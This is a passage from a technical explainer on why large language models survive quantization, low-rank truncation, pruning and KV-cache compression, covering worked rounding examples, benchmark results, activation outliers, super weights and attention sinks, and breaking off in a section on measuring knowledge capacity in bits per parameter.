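# Why large language models tolerate quantization, low-rank truncation and KV-cache compression, and what this shows about how they store information

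## Background: what a language model stores and how it is compressed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Running one takes a lot of memory, so engineers compress it by rounding its numbers to a small set of values, replacing its matrices with simpler ones, or deleting parts of it. A compressed model often scores nearly as well on standard tests as the original. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in what they imply about how the network stores information.

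Compression can act on a model's weights, its activations and its key-value (KV) cache. Weights stop changing once training ends. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. The model also computes the KV cache from the text, but keeps it until the text ends.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Most weights are in large matrices, and the network's basic operation is to multiply a vector by one of these matrices. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes). *Quantization from the ground up*, an explainer by Sam Rose published by the software company ngrok, gives the example of Qwen-3-Coder-Next, whose 80 billion weights take up 159.4 GB.

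An activation is any number the model computes as it runs. Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In a typical model with 8 billion weights, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. Each layer contains an attention block, which lets tokens affect one another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

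Each of the two blocks computes something from the token's vector and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself. Every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and those matrices together would not change the model's output.

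### Keys, values, queries and the cache

Attention moves information from one token to another. For each token, the model multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the query q of the current token and compares it with the key k of every token so far, the current one included. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up), divided by the square root of the vector length d. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

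w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight: Σ_i w_i v_i. If there are two tokens and their scores after the division are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 times the first value plus 0.12 times the second. A token's key determines how much weight it receives, and its value determines what it contributes. D'Alberto (2026) points out in *Statistical Inference and Quality Measures of KV Cache Quantisations Inspired by TurboQuant* that an error in a key therefore passes through an exponential, while an error in a value adds to the output in proportion to the token's attention weight.

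Each layer runs several of these operations side by side, called heads, with separate matrices for each.

When the model moves on to the next token, the keys and values of the earlier ones stay as they were. Only the new token's query, key and value need computing. The program therefore saves the old keys and values in memory, and this store is the KV cache. The model writes each entry once and reads it again for every token that follows. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size as

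2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 counts keys and values. Take Llama-3.1-8B, one of the test models in *RefineKV* (2026). It has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (each shared by four query heads) and 128 dimensions per head. That makes 65,536 numbers for every token. At 16 bits each they fill 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. The longest text the model accepts is 131,072 tokens, and a cache of that length takes 16 GiB, roughly as much as all the model's weights. Storing the same numbers in 3 bits would bring it down to 3 GiB before overheads, which, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), include scale factors, format metadata, padding and temporary workspace.

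A server can use one copy of the weights for many users at once, but each conversation needs its own cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, calculates that a model with 70 billion weights needs close to 1 TiB of cache to serve a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each.

### Rounding to a grid

Quantization means storing numbers on a small grid of allowed values. With b bits the grid has at most 2^b points, so 16 points at 4 bits and 4 points at 2 bits. The simplest scheme is symmetric rounding. Given a list of numbers x, compute a step size

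s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

then divide every number by s and round to the nearest whole number. The program stores the whole numbers together with s, and multiplies them back when it needs the originals.

To quantize the vector (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2) to 4 bits, we divide the largest entry, 1.1, by 2³ − 1 = 7, which gives a step of about 0.157. Dividing the vector by the step gives (1.91, −5.09, 7, 1.27), which rounds to (2, −5, 7, 1). Multiplying by the step again gives about (0.31, −0.79, 1.10, 0.16). Rounding moves each entry by at most half a step, but the error is largest for small entries relative to their size. Here 1.1 is recovered exactly, while 0.2 loses about a fifth of its size.

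The step grows quickly as the number of bits falls, because the divisor drops from 127 at 8 bits to 7 at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the same vector rounds to (0, −1.1, 1.1, 0).

In practice, each block of weights has its own scale, rather than the whole model sharing one step size. Blocks usually contain 32 to 256 weights, according to ngrok's explainer. A 16-bit scale shared by 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Smaller blocks take more storage, but they limit the harm from an outlier, a number far larger than its neighbours, because it increases the step size only within its own block. If the numbers lie mostly on one side of zero, an asymmetric scheme shifts the grid as well as scaling it, but must also store the shift.

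Rounding to the nearest point treats each weight separately. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run sample text through the model and use the results to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals, even if some weights move further than they would under nearest rounding. The sample can be small. Felicio (2026) used 128 passages of 512 tokens in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*.

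All of this is post-training quantization, in which the developer rounds a finished model and does not train it again. In quantization-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training so that the network adapts to the coarse grid. If a model still works well after post-training quantization, that is evidence about the model that ordinary training produced. Good performance after quantization-aware training is weaker evidence of this, because the training may have changed the weights to tolerate rounding.

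Quantization methods are labeled by the numbers they round and the bits they keep. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and the program usually expands each weight back to 16 bits just before multiplying. W4A4KV4 means 4 bits each for weights, activations and KV cache. Activations are harder to quantize because they don't exist until the model processes a text. The program must either compute their scales at that point or use scales fixed beforehand from sample text, which assumes that later texts will be similar.

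### Dropping directions, weights and tokens

Low-rank truncation works on a whole matrix. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. To apply the matrix to a vector, one can measure how far the vector extends along each input direction, multiply by the singular value to get the length along the matching output direction, and add the resulting vectors. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

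Take the matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). It splits into two pieces:

- a piece with singular value 10 along the direction (1, 1), which as a matrix has rows (5, 5) and (5, 5);
- a piece with singular value 2 along the direction (1, −1), which has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Truncation keeps the pieces with the largest singular values and discards the rest. In this example, keeping only the first piece leaves the matrix with rows (5, 5) and (5, 5). Each piece's share of the matrix's energy is proportional to the square of its singular value, so the truncated matrix retains 100/104 of the energy, or 96%. At a threshold of 90%, the original matrix has an effective rank of one, because one piece is enough to hold 90% of the energy.

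The effect of truncation on the output depends on the input. The vector (1, 1) gives (10, 10) with either matrix, but (1, −1) gives (2, −2) with the original and (0, 0) with the truncated version. Rounding slightly changes the output for nearly every input, whereas truncation leaves the output unchanged for some inputs and reduces it to zero for others. Keeping the largest singular values gives the closest possible matrix of a given rank, measured by the squared differences between entries, but this measure doesn't account for which inputs the model receives.

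Low-rank truncation saves storage by replacing the full matrix with a smaller set of directions. A square matrix of width n holds n² numbers, while r directions need about 2nr. At a width of 4,096, a developer has to discard half the directions before saving anything, and keeping 1,024 of them halves the storage. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) describes low-rank methods that apply the same idea to the cache. They project keys and values into a narrower space, so each token needs fewer numbers, which stay at full precision unless the developer rounds them too.

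Pruning deletes weights. It can set individual weights to zero, chosen by size or estimated importance, or it can remove whole rows, columns or layers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) examines Wanda, which zeroes individual weights; SliceGPT, which removes rows and columns from the weight matrices; and a method that drops the last few layers.

Cache eviction deletes the keys and values of some earlier tokens. *ManifoldKV* (2026) describes the common method, which scores every cached token and drops the lowest-scoring ones until the cache fits a fixed budget. Some methods score a token by how much attention it has received so far. Others go by position and keep, for example, the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Singh stresses that eviction is irreversible. If a later question depends on a deleted passage, the model can no longer attend to that passage.

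*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) distinguishes eviction, which determines which tokens remain, from quantization, which determines how precisely they are stored. Developers can combine the two, and the savings multiply. In the 16 GiB example, keeping one token in four leaves 4 GiB, and storing those tokens at 3 bits per value leaves 0.75 GiB. Singh warns that the effects on quality do not combine as simply.

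### Measuring the damage

We can judge a compressed model by whether its stored numbers are still close to the originals and whether it still behaves as it did before compression.

D'Alberto measures the error in the stored numbers in two ways. Relative squared error is the squared length of the difference between the old and new vectors, divided by the squared length of the old one. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it measures only the change in direction, not in length. For the four-number vector at 4 bits, the relative squared error is about 0.001 and the cosine distance is about 0.0005.

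Behaviour is harder to measure. The most common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better. Because perplexity depends on an average, it can stay the same when individual predictions change. If compression changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.625, their product is still 0.25, so the perplexity is still 2.

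Perplexity also takes no notice of the wrong tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does, because it compares the model's whole probability distribution before compression, p, with the distribution q afterwards:

KL = Σ p log(p/q), summed over all possible next tokens

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is correct, perplexity does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.04. Experimenters normally feed both models the same text up to each point, because otherwise one early difference would lead the models to produce different text and make later comparisons meaningless. KL divergence has no upper limit, and ngrok advises comparing it only between versions of the same model.

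Task accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly, is the easiest figure to interpret but has the same weakness as perplexity. If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and compression turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy is still 70% even though 16 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They class accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, which measure how good a model is, and KL divergence and flips as distance metrics, which measure how much it differs from the original. Felicio instead uses "flip" for a position in the text where the model's most probable next token changes, whether or not any final answer changes.

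The size of an error in a model's stored numbers does not determine how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a query is (1, 0) and a key is (2, 5), so their dot product is 2. Replacing the key with (2, 0) removes most of its length, but the dot product is still 2, so the attention weights for this query do not change. Softmax also exactly cancels any error that adds the same amount to every token's score. But a model may give the most likely next word a probability of 0.41 and the second most likely 0.40. A tiny change in the model's weights can then swap the two, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different word.

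## Most numbers can be rounded coarsely, but a few cannot

The error in a model's stored numbers predicts its behaviour poorly, so the evidence has to come from compressing whole models and testing them. Most models lose little when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, but most stop working at 2 bits. Activations are harder to round without damage, mainly because a few are enormous. Some models also depend so heavily on a few individual numbers that removing one ruins the output.

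### Rounding and deleting weights

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, with one scale for every 128 weights and activations kept at 16 bits, lowered the 8B model's average on seven standard tests from 74.1 to 73.1 and left the 405B model's at 86.8. On a harder set of tests, scored so that guessing earns zero, the 8B model fell from 27.6 to 26.5 and the 405B model from 48.7 to 48.2. Some of these differences are noise. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits raised the 8B model's score on the harder set to 28.0, and rounding is unlikely to have made the model more capable.

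The choice of rounding method mattered more in open-ended work than on the standard tests. Before rounding, the 8B model solved 67.3% of the problems in HumanEval, which require writing short programs. It solved 67.1% after rounding with GPTQ and 63.0% after rounding with AWQ, although AWQ scored slightly higher on the standard tests.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base at precisions down to 2 bits on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The model scored 76.7% before rounding and 76.6% with 8-bit weights. At 4 bits it scored 70.2% with nearest rounding and 73.8% with AWQ. At 3 bits it scored 57.7% with AWQ, and at 2 bits it scored about 25% with every method they tried, the same as guessing. With AWQ, perplexity on web text rose from 10.4 before rounding to 11.2 at 4 bits, 14.4 at 3 bits and 8.6 million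 at 2 bits. Assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the 2-bit model predicted text worse than uniform guessing.

Zheng and colleagues used one scale for each whole row of weights in these runs, which may explain part of the gap between their 4-bit losses and Kurtić's. Model size also matters. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen3-14B-Base lost 2.2 points on MMLU and Qwen3-0.6B-Base lost 11.9.

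*Beyond 4 Bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found the same fall in three other models. At 4 bits, the best method lowered the models' average scores over seven question-answering tests by between 1.3 and 2.3 points. Scores on tests that required written answers could fall further. Phi-4-mini's average on a maths test and a programming test, for example, fell from 73.2 to 65.8. At 2 bits, all three models scored about 29% on the question-answering tests, roughly what guessing gives, and zero on the written tests.

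Those 2-bit models rounded each weight separately. Sukthanker and colleagues also tried a codebook, which rounds several weights together to the nearest entry in a list of allowed vectors. At about 2.3 bits per weight, the models scored between 63% and 66% on the same questions, compared with 71% to 73% before rounding. So the collapse at 2 bits depends on how the weights are rounded as well as on the number of bits. The codebook helped Phi-4-mini's written answers much less, and they scored only 12.2.

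Deleting weights can do more harm than rounding them, especially when whole layers are removed. *PIP* (2025) reports that removing 12.5% of OPT-6.7B, an older model, raised its perplexity from 13.2 to 15.6, and removing 31.2% raised it to 35.3. By comparison, rounding Qwen3-8B-Base from 16 bits to 4 saves three-quarters of the storage (not counting the scales) and raised its perplexity by less than a tenth.

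Pruning does less damage when it uses sample text to estimate how much each weight matters. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) tested two methods that do this, SparseGPT and Wanda, and both left perplexity close to the original for most models. Deleting the smallest weights did the most damage, which suggests that a weight's size alone is a poor measure of its importance. But neither SparseGPT nor Wanda is safe for every model. Wanda, for example, raised the perplexity of Falcon-7B from 19.9 to 85.7.

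| Change to the weights | Model | Method | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | Qwen3-8B-Base | Nearest rounding | MMLU | 76.7% | 76.6% | Zheng and colleagues |
| 4 bits | Llama-3.1-405B | GPTQ | Seven standard tests | 86.8 | 86.8 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | Seven standard tests | 74.1 | 73.1 | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 4 bits | Qwen3-8B-Base | AWQ | MMLU | 76.7% | 73.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
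| 3 bits | Qwen3-8B-Base | AWQ | MMLU | 76.7% | 57.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2 bits | Qwen3-8B-Base | GPTQ | MMLU | 76.7% | 24.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2 bits | Phi-4-mini | SpinQuant | Seven question-answering tests | 71.0% | 29.3% | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| About 2.3 bits, codebook | Phi-4-mini | YAQA | Seven question-answering tests | 71.0% | 63.3% | Sukthanker and colleagues |
| 12.5% removed | OPT-6.7B | PIP | Perplexity | 13.2 | 15.6 | *PIP* |
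| 31.2% removed | OPT-6.7B | PIP | Perplexity | 13.2 | 35.3 | *PIP* |

### How one large activation spoils the rest

Rounding activations to 8 bits does little harm, but rounding them to 4 bits can sharply reduce accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues found almost no loss when they stored weights and activations as 8-bit floating-point numbers, and small losses with 8-bit integers. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 75.5% on MMLU with 8-bit weights and activations, 61.6% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 24.8% with both at 4 bits. Zheng and colleagues suspect that outliers in the activations are responsible.

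The earlier four-number example shows how this can happen. Rounding (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2) to 4 bits used a step of 0.157 and barely changed the vector. Adding a fifth value, 20, raises the step to 20/7, or 2.86. Every value within half a step of zero rounds to zero, and this range, called the deadzone, now extends 1.43 on either side of zero. All four original values fall inside it, so the vector becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 20).

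With 8 bits, the step would be 20/127, which is again 0.157. An outlier 18 times larger than the next value thus reduces the precision of the other numbers by four bits. A model with such outliers can work with 8-bit activations but fail with 4-bit ones.

The usual error measures are small even though four of the five numbers have been rounded to zero. The vector's relative squared error is 0.005 and its cosine distance is 0.0025, because the one number that rounding left intact dominates both measures.

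Real activations contain outliers larger than this. Dettmers and colleagues described them in 2022, along with a method, LLM.int8(), for handling them. According to Kurtić and colleagues' summary of that work, the outliers can be 100 times larger than the average. If one scale must cover such a value, a 4-bit step is about 14 times the average, and anything below seven times the average rounds to zero. At 8 bits the step is 0.8 times the average, which is coarse but usable.

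These outliers occur in the same few channels, or positions in the activation vector. LLM.int8() picks out those channels while the model runs and multiplies them separately at higher precision, which takes time. SmoothQuant finds them beforehand from sample text. It divides each channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged. For example, 20 × 0.05 becomes 5 × 0.2. This makes the activations easier to round but the weights harder. When Kurtić and colleagues rounded the 70B model to 8-bit integers, it lost accuracy noticeably until they applied SmoothQuant.

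Zheng and colleagues also used SmoothQuant, and the harder-to-round weights may explain part of their loss at W4A8. Other methods lose less with 8-bit activations. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) reports that openPangu-Embedded-7B, rounded with SpinQuant, kept 95.1% of its original accuracy with 4-bit weights alone and 94.5% with 8-bit activations as well.

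Another remedy is to use smaller blocks, so that each outlier affects fewer numbers. *Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) rounded both weights and activations to NVFP4, a 4-bit format in which 16 neighbouring numbers share a scale. Storing the scales brings the total to about 4.5 bits per number. The allowed values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, times the scale. They are closer together near zero, where most of the numbers are.

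Ding and colleagues compared nine methods on seven tests with 15,461 questions in all. Depending on the method, Qwen3.5-397B kept between 93.9% and 99.4% of its original accuracy, and Llama-3.3-70B kept between 91.8% and 100.8%. SmoothQuant had reduced Qwen3-8B-Base to chance accuracy with 4-bit activations, but in this comparison SmoothQuant combined with GPTQ kept 97.6% of the larger Qwen model's accuracy and 99.3% of Llama's. Both models are much larger than Qwen3-8B, so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to the smaller blocks.

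Some individual test scores changed much more than the averages. On GPQA-Diamond, a short test of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's score fell from 55.1% to 43.4% with the weakest method. Llama's score on the same test rose from 37.9% to 44.4% with another method, so part of the variation must be chance.

### Why keys and values get different treatment

Keys also have channels that are large for nearly every token. KIVI, a 2-bit cache method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore gives keys a scale for each channel, shared across tokens, and values a scale for each token, shared across channels (as described in Nedelkoski, Acker and colleagues, 2026, *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression*).

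Suppose keys have only two channels, and four tokens have the keys (19, 0.3), (20, −0.8), (21, 1.1) and (20, 0.2). With one 4-bit scale per token, each step is about 3, so the second number of every key rounds to zero. With one scale per channel, the step for the second channel (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2) is 0.157 again. The first channel runs only from 19 to 21, so an asymmetric 4-bit grid can cover it in steps of 0.13.

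The small second channel is worth protecting this way because it contains much of the difference between the four tokens. The first channel adds nearly the same amount to every token's attention score, and softmax cancels any amount common to all the scores.

Using a separate scale for each token works well for values, which do not pass through softmax. An unusually large value vector then makes only its own rounding coarser, and its error matters little when the token receives little attention.

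With a separate scale for each channel, a program must wait for a group of tokens to arrive before it can set the scales, so it keeps the newest keys unrounded until then. Many cache methods keep such a window of recent tokens at full precision, which affects what tests can detect.

Nedelkoski and colleagues measured this effect while testing their own method, which rounds a key's coordinates eight at a time to the nearest of 65,536 points. The points come from the E8 lattice, the densest possible arrangement of equal spheres in eight dimensions. Rounding each coordinate separately divides the space into cubes, whose corners lie far from their centres. The cells of the E8 lattice are closer to spheres, so the same number of points leaves smaller errors. Each point's index takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per coordinate, and storing the key's length raises this to 2.25 bits. In a test on random vectors,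 the cosine similarity between the original and rounded versions was 0.954, compared with 0.920 for a method that rounded coordinates separately at 3 bits.

With 2-bit values as well, the method shrinks the cache of Llama-3.1-8B from 131,072 bytes per token to 21,728. Perplexity on web text, with 4,096 tokens of context, rose from 10.9 to 11.4. It rose to 12.1 with TurboQuant, which rounded each coordinate of the keys to 3 bits, and to 47.4 with KIVI at 2 bits. The harm from KIVI varied widely between models, and it raised Falcon3-7B's perplexity only from 15.2 to 16.7. On that model, TurboQuant did slightly better than the lattice.

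On three multiple-choice tests, however, the scores barely differed. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.4% with the original cache, 62.2% with KIVI and 62.3% with each of the other two methods. With every method, the model also retrieved a single planted fact every time from contexts of up to 16,000 tokens.

All of these runs kept the latest 128 tokens unrounded. When Nedelkoski and colleagues reduced this window to zero, the methods also differed in accuracy, but with 128 tokens the differences nearly disappeared again. A multiple-choice question often fits into 128 tokens, so the model may read it at full precision, while the worked examples before it are mostly in the rounded part of the cache. Nedelkoski and colleagues interpret the equal scores as evidence that rounding preserved what the model needs from those examples, but the scores could also be equal because the model needs very little from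 them.

Longer tasks depend more on old cache entries. In *UltraQuant*, Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues at the chip maker AMD (2026) tested 4-bit caches on SWE-bench Lite, in which models repair faults in real software. MiniMax M2.5 solved 59 of 100 tasks instead of 62, and Qwen3-235B solved 24 instead of 28. Differences of this size could be due to chance, since Qwen3-235B solved only 21 with an 8-bit cache. The loss was clearer on RULER, a set of retrieval tests with contexts of up to 131,000 tokens, where MiniMax's score fell from 74.0 to 67.1, although Qwen3.5-35B's stayed at 99.4. Even in these "4-bit" caches, the entries for the first two and last two attention layers were kept in 16 bits.

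| What is rounded | Model | Method | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W8A8 | Qwen3-8B-Base | SmoothQuant | MMLU | 76.7% | 75.5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| W4A8 | Qwen3-8B-Base | SmoothQuant | MMLU | 76.7% | 61.6% | Zheng and colleagues |
| W4A4 | Qwen3-8B-Base | SmoothQuant | MMLU | 76.7% | 24.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| W4A4, blocks of 16 | Qwen3.5-397B | Weakest and best of nine | Share of original accuracy, seven tests | 100% | 93.9% to 99.4% | Ding and colleagues |
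| W4A4, blocks of 16 | Llama-3.3-70B | Weakest and best of nine | Share of original accuracy, seven tests | 100% | 91.8% to 100.8% | Ding and colleagues |
| 4-bit cache | MiniMax M2.5 | UltraQuant | SWE-bench Lite, tasks out of 100 | 62 | 59 | Chakrabarti and colleagues |
| 4-bit cache | MiniMax M2.5 | UltraQuant | RULER | 74.0 | 67.1 | Chakrabarti and colleagues |
| 2-bit cache | Llama-3.1-8B | KIVI | Perplexity, web text | 10.9 | 47.4 | Nedelkoski and colleagues |
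| 2-bit cache | Llama-3.1-8B | KIVI | Three multiple-choice tests | 62.4% | 62.2% | Nedelkoski and colleagues |
| 2-bit cache | Llama-3.1-8B | E8 lattice | Perplexity, web text | 10.9 | 11.4 | Nedelkoski and colleagues |

### Massive activations and super weights

The residual stream has the most extreme outliers. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of several open models. In Qwen3-235B, two coordinates of the first token's vector exceed 1,000. Values like these, which appear in a few coordinates of a few tokens, are known as massive activations. One of the two, coordinate 1423, is also unusually large for most other tokens, whatever the text. Qiu and colleagues call such a coordinate a residual sink and place the outlier channels that Dettmers found in the same class. According to earlier work they cite, clipping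 massive activations in a trained model often makes its output nearly random.

In some models, removing a single weight can turn coherent text into gibberish. Apple's research summary *The “Super Weight”* reports that setting one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero reduces the model's accuracy to guessing level and raises its perplexity by three orders of magnitude. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, some of them larger, does only marginal harm.

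Apple's researchers call these critical numbers super weights and list one to six in each of nine models. They are in the last matrix of a feed-forward block, usually in one of the first few layers. A super weight multiplies a large input, producing a huge value in one coordinate of the residual stream. This value keeps the same position and size through the later layers, regardless of the prompt. Without the super weight, the model gives far more probability to very common words such as "the" and less to words that carry meaning.

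One run of the model is enough to find a super weight. A spike in the matrix's output identifies the row, and a spike in its input identifies the column. Looking for the largest weights does not work. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that the listed super weights are critical in two sizes of the OLMo model, but removing the largest weights from two other models had no effect. Those models may have no super weights, or a search by size may have missed them.

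Rounding a super weight does less damage than deleting it, because a large weight is still large after rounding. If it is the largest in its block, symmetric rounding reproduces it exactly. Apple's researchers kept the super weight intact, clipped the other outliers and could then use nearest rounding with much larger blocks than usual.

### What the outliers do

A value that stays the same for every prompt carries no information about the prompt. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers instead control the size of the other numbers, through the transformer's two normalizing operations, softmax and RMSNorm.

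Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, even when a head has nothing useful to contribute. In many models, the first token receives most of the attention from nearly every later token. Such a token is called an attention sink. Its value vector is small, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the output. In the earlier two-token example, scores of 2 and 0 gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If we add a sink with a score of 5 and a value vector near zero, those weights fall to 0.047 and 0.006. The ratio between them stays the same, but the head's output is about 19 times smaller.

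Massive activations help create these attention sinks. After normalization, a vector with one or two very large coordinates is close to zero in all its other coordinates. It therefore produces nearly the same key in every text, and the model can learn to direct attention to that key.

Before each block reads the residual stream, RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root mean square, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight. For the vector (0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2), the root mean square is 0.70. Adding a fifth coordinate of 20 raises it to 8.97, so the four small values come out almost 13 times smaller. Changing the 20 to 40 would roughly halve them.

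Very little of the outlier itself reaches the next block. In the models that Qiu and colleagues examined, the learned weights for outlier coordinates are far below average, for example 0.006 where the typical weight is 1. Normalization with these weights turns the 20 into 0.013 and the 1.1 into 0.12. If a program rounded the vector to (0, 0, 0, 0, 20) just before this step, the relative squared error would be 0.5% before normalization but 99% afterwards, because the rounding would have removed nearly everything that the next block would have received.

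Qiu and colleagues tested the explanation by training models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations clipped at 100 or below | Training failed | – |
| RMSNorm replaced by a function that treats each coordinate separately | 73 | 2.216 |
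| Gate added to attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gates added to attention and after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

Without normalization the outliers nearly disappeared, but the model learned much less well and trained successfully only at a low learning rate. Clipping the activations while keeping normalization also harmed the model. Adding gates, which are small learned components that scale a block's numbers up or down directly, shrank the outliers and slightly improved the loss. These results are consistent if the model needs some way to rescale its numbers and uses outliers when its design provides no better one. Most of the differences in loss are small, though, and these models are tiny by current standards. Qiu and colleagues also ran experiments with up to 24 billion weights and a trillion tokens.

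### Training choices that create or prevent outliers

Released models show the effect of such choices too. Qwen3-Next has gates in its attention layers, and its largest activation is 38.5, whereas Qwen3-235B has activations above 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a learned sink built into softmax, so no real token has to serve as one, and it has no massive activations. Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS both still have residual sinks, as one would expect if softmax and RMSNorm cause outliers separately.

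The choice of function inside the feed-forward block also affects the size of outliers. Most current models use one called SwiGLU. When Qiu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid-based version, which produces smaller values, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, but the loss rose to 1.975. When they also added a gate to attention, the sigmoid version's loss fell to 1.955, slightly lower than SwiGLU's with the same gate. Part of SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come from how easily it produces outliers.

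Architecture changes can also worsen outliers. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B had stronger attention sinks and larger outliers when it was modified to apply a normalized mixture across layers as well as across tokens.

These choices also affect how well a model compresses. Qiu and colleagues report that models trained with gates after RMSNorm lost only 1.2 points at W4A4. Qwen3-8B-Base fell to chance at that setting, but it has a different design and was rounded with a different method, so the comparison is loose. Still, the experiments show that a developer can remove much of the obstacle to 4-bit activations before training starts, without giving up accuracy.

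### What the exceptions mean for redundancy

Llama-7B and several other models have super weights, so they are not redundant in the sense that any few of their weights could be removed without harm. Typical weights may still be redundant, and Apple's experiment supports this narrower claim, since thousands of other outlier weights could be removed with little harm. But it requires a way to separate typical weights from critical ones, and neither the pruning results nor the search for super weights supports using size for this.

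Rounding and deletion also test different kinds of redundancy. A model that works with 4-bit weights does not need their exact values, but it may still need every weight. For example, Llama-7B's super weight can lose precision but cannot be set to zero.

These exceptions do not show that a model keeps its knowledge in a few places. If Qiu and colleagues are right, outliers mainly set the scale for other numbers, and in their experiments gates could do much of this rescaling instead. A constant can be essential to a calculation while holding very little information. What the model has computed about the text would then lie mostly in the ordinary values, which are the ones that get rounded to zero when an outlier stretches the quantization range.

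Qwen3-8B-Base falls to chance accuracy with 4-bit activations, most likely because outliers take up the grid's range and leave the ordinary values with far fewer than 4 bits. We can infer little from this result about how many bits those values need. Larger models with a separate scale for every 16 numbers keep most of their accuracy at the same nominal precision, and the simple claim that models are redundant is much closer to the truth for them.

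## First explanation: models do not use all the bits they are given

A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values. If training puts only two or three bits of information into each weight, a format with far fewer possible values still has room for everything the model has learned. On this view, models work with 4-bit weights and fail with 2-bit weights because the number of bits they need lies in between. That is close to the pattern in Qwen3-8B-Base and the other models that Zheng, Sukthanker and their colleagues tested.

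Measurements of how much models learn support the first half of this argument. Small models trained to memorize as much as possible store between 2 and 4 bits per weight. The second half is weaker, because rounding weights to a grid can destroy a model's knowledge even when the grid has enough capacity to hold it.

### Counting stored facts

Because nobody knows how much information ordinary text contains, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's name from 160 million possibilities, then chose six attributes at random: a gender, a birth date (67,200 options), a birth city (200), a university (300), a main subject (100) and an employer (263). Because the choices are random, a model cannot work out one attribute from another and has to store them all.

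There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations of attributes, so it takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits, to specify one person's. Allen-Zhu and Li define a model's knowledge capacity, in bits per parameter, as

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of attribute combinations and P the number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. The model's average loss on a person's full name is p₁, and its average loss on all six attributes together is p₂.

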